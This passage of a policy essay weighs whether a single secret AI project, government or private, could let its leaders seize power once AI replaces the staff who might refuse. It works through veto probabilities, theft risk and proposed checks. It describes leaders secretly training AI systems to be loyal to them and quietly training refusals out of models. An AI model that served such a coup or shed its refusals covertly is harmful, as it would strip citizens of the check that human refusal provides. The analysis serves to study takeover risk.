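Forethought sees a single secret project as a danger in itself. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed soldiers, officials and technicians, and could be stopped if enough of them refused or raised the alarm. AI systems that can do those jobs remove this obstacle, especially if leaders have secretly trained the systems to be loyal to them. A single project would also leave nobody outside it with equally capable AI to resist them, and heavy secrecy would mean few people knew what its systems could do.

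Aschenbrenner accepts part of this argument. He warned in a footnote that the head of a private AI company could overthrow the government without the cooperation of staff, because AI would be doing most of the staff's work by then. He used this as a reason to put the government in charge. But automation would free a government official from relying on staff in the same way.

Insiders told Harris and Harris that in February 2025 AI was writing up to half of the code at their companies. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude had written over 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September. Those figures overstate how replaceable the engineers are, because they increasingly spend their time directing and reviewing the work. A better guide is Anthropic's September 2026 estimate that Claude led 26 percent of research and development in August,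 under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February.

So people still led about three-quarters of Anthropic's research that summer, and they seem to have done much of the hardest part themselves. In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, which tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent.

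A mass refusal at a frontier AI company would still have done serious harm to its work in late 2026. That may not last, given how much Claude's share grew in six months. A project's leaders may also be able to misuse the models they already have without any new research.

In the earlier illustration with 20 engineers, 5 refusals stop the project. Suppose AI tools let any 10 of the engineers do all the work. Stopping the project would then take 11 refusals, and the chance of a veto would fall from 76 percent to under 2 percent, even though the engineers were no more willing to cooperate. Screening had a similar effect only by changing who was on the staff.

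### The case for a government project

Supporters of a government project reply that private control would be worse, because a chief executive with superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, would not answer to voters and might face no effective check. Aschenbrenner points out that laws, courts and shared norms, such as "generals refusing to follow illegal orders", have restrained the US government for centuries, while OpenAI's special governance structure collapsed the first time it was tested. He suggests that the Senate should confirm the project's key officials and that Congress should know about the project from the start, which was not the case with the Manhattan Project.

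This is a good argument against leaving everything to companies. A staff veto is not very democratic either, since nobody elected the engineers. But one of the restraints he lists is that the people who carry out orders can refuse, and that restraint would weaken if AI carried out the orders instead.

A second argument for a cleared project is the risk of theft. Harris and Harris think that China's intelligence services have almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI company. Their evidence comes largely from unnamed officials, so outsiders can't check it, but the threat is plausible. If thieves copied a dangerous model, people abroad could run it even if American staff refused to work on it. Aschenbrenner says that in 2024 thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, though only dozens at each company needed the details of any one breakthrough.

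Letting fewer people know a secret would reduce both thefts and warnings. If each person had a 1 percent chance of disclosing it, the chance of at least one disclosure would be about 95 percent among 300 people and 26 percent among 30, whether the disclosure was to a foreign spy or a newspaper.

Some supporters would build in the checks from the start. Harris and Harris want independent approvals for major decisions and the ability to halt development if security fails, the AI looks uncontrollable or oversight breaks down. They would not let anyone use a highly persuasive model alone. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a government project keep checking whether it can control its systems and stay ready to abandon rapid development. Forethought wants developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup.

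These checks would be stronger than anything AI companies have now, provided that the people in charge couldn't remove them. But a president who can dismiss the project's director and inspector general may be able to replace them with people who approve everything. Only technical staff would be able to tell whether someone had quietly trained the refusals out of a model, so this safeguard still depends on a few people who are able and willing to speak up.

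The remaining reply is that automation could make those few people more powerful. If AI did most of the work and only six experts understood the rest, the project might not survive losing two of them. If each expert had a 10 percent chance of refusing, as screened staff did in the earlier illustration, the chance of a veto would be about 11 percent, compared with 4 percent for the screened team of 20. But managers can choose six people much more carefully than 20. If they found experts who each had a 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance of a veto would be about 3 percent.
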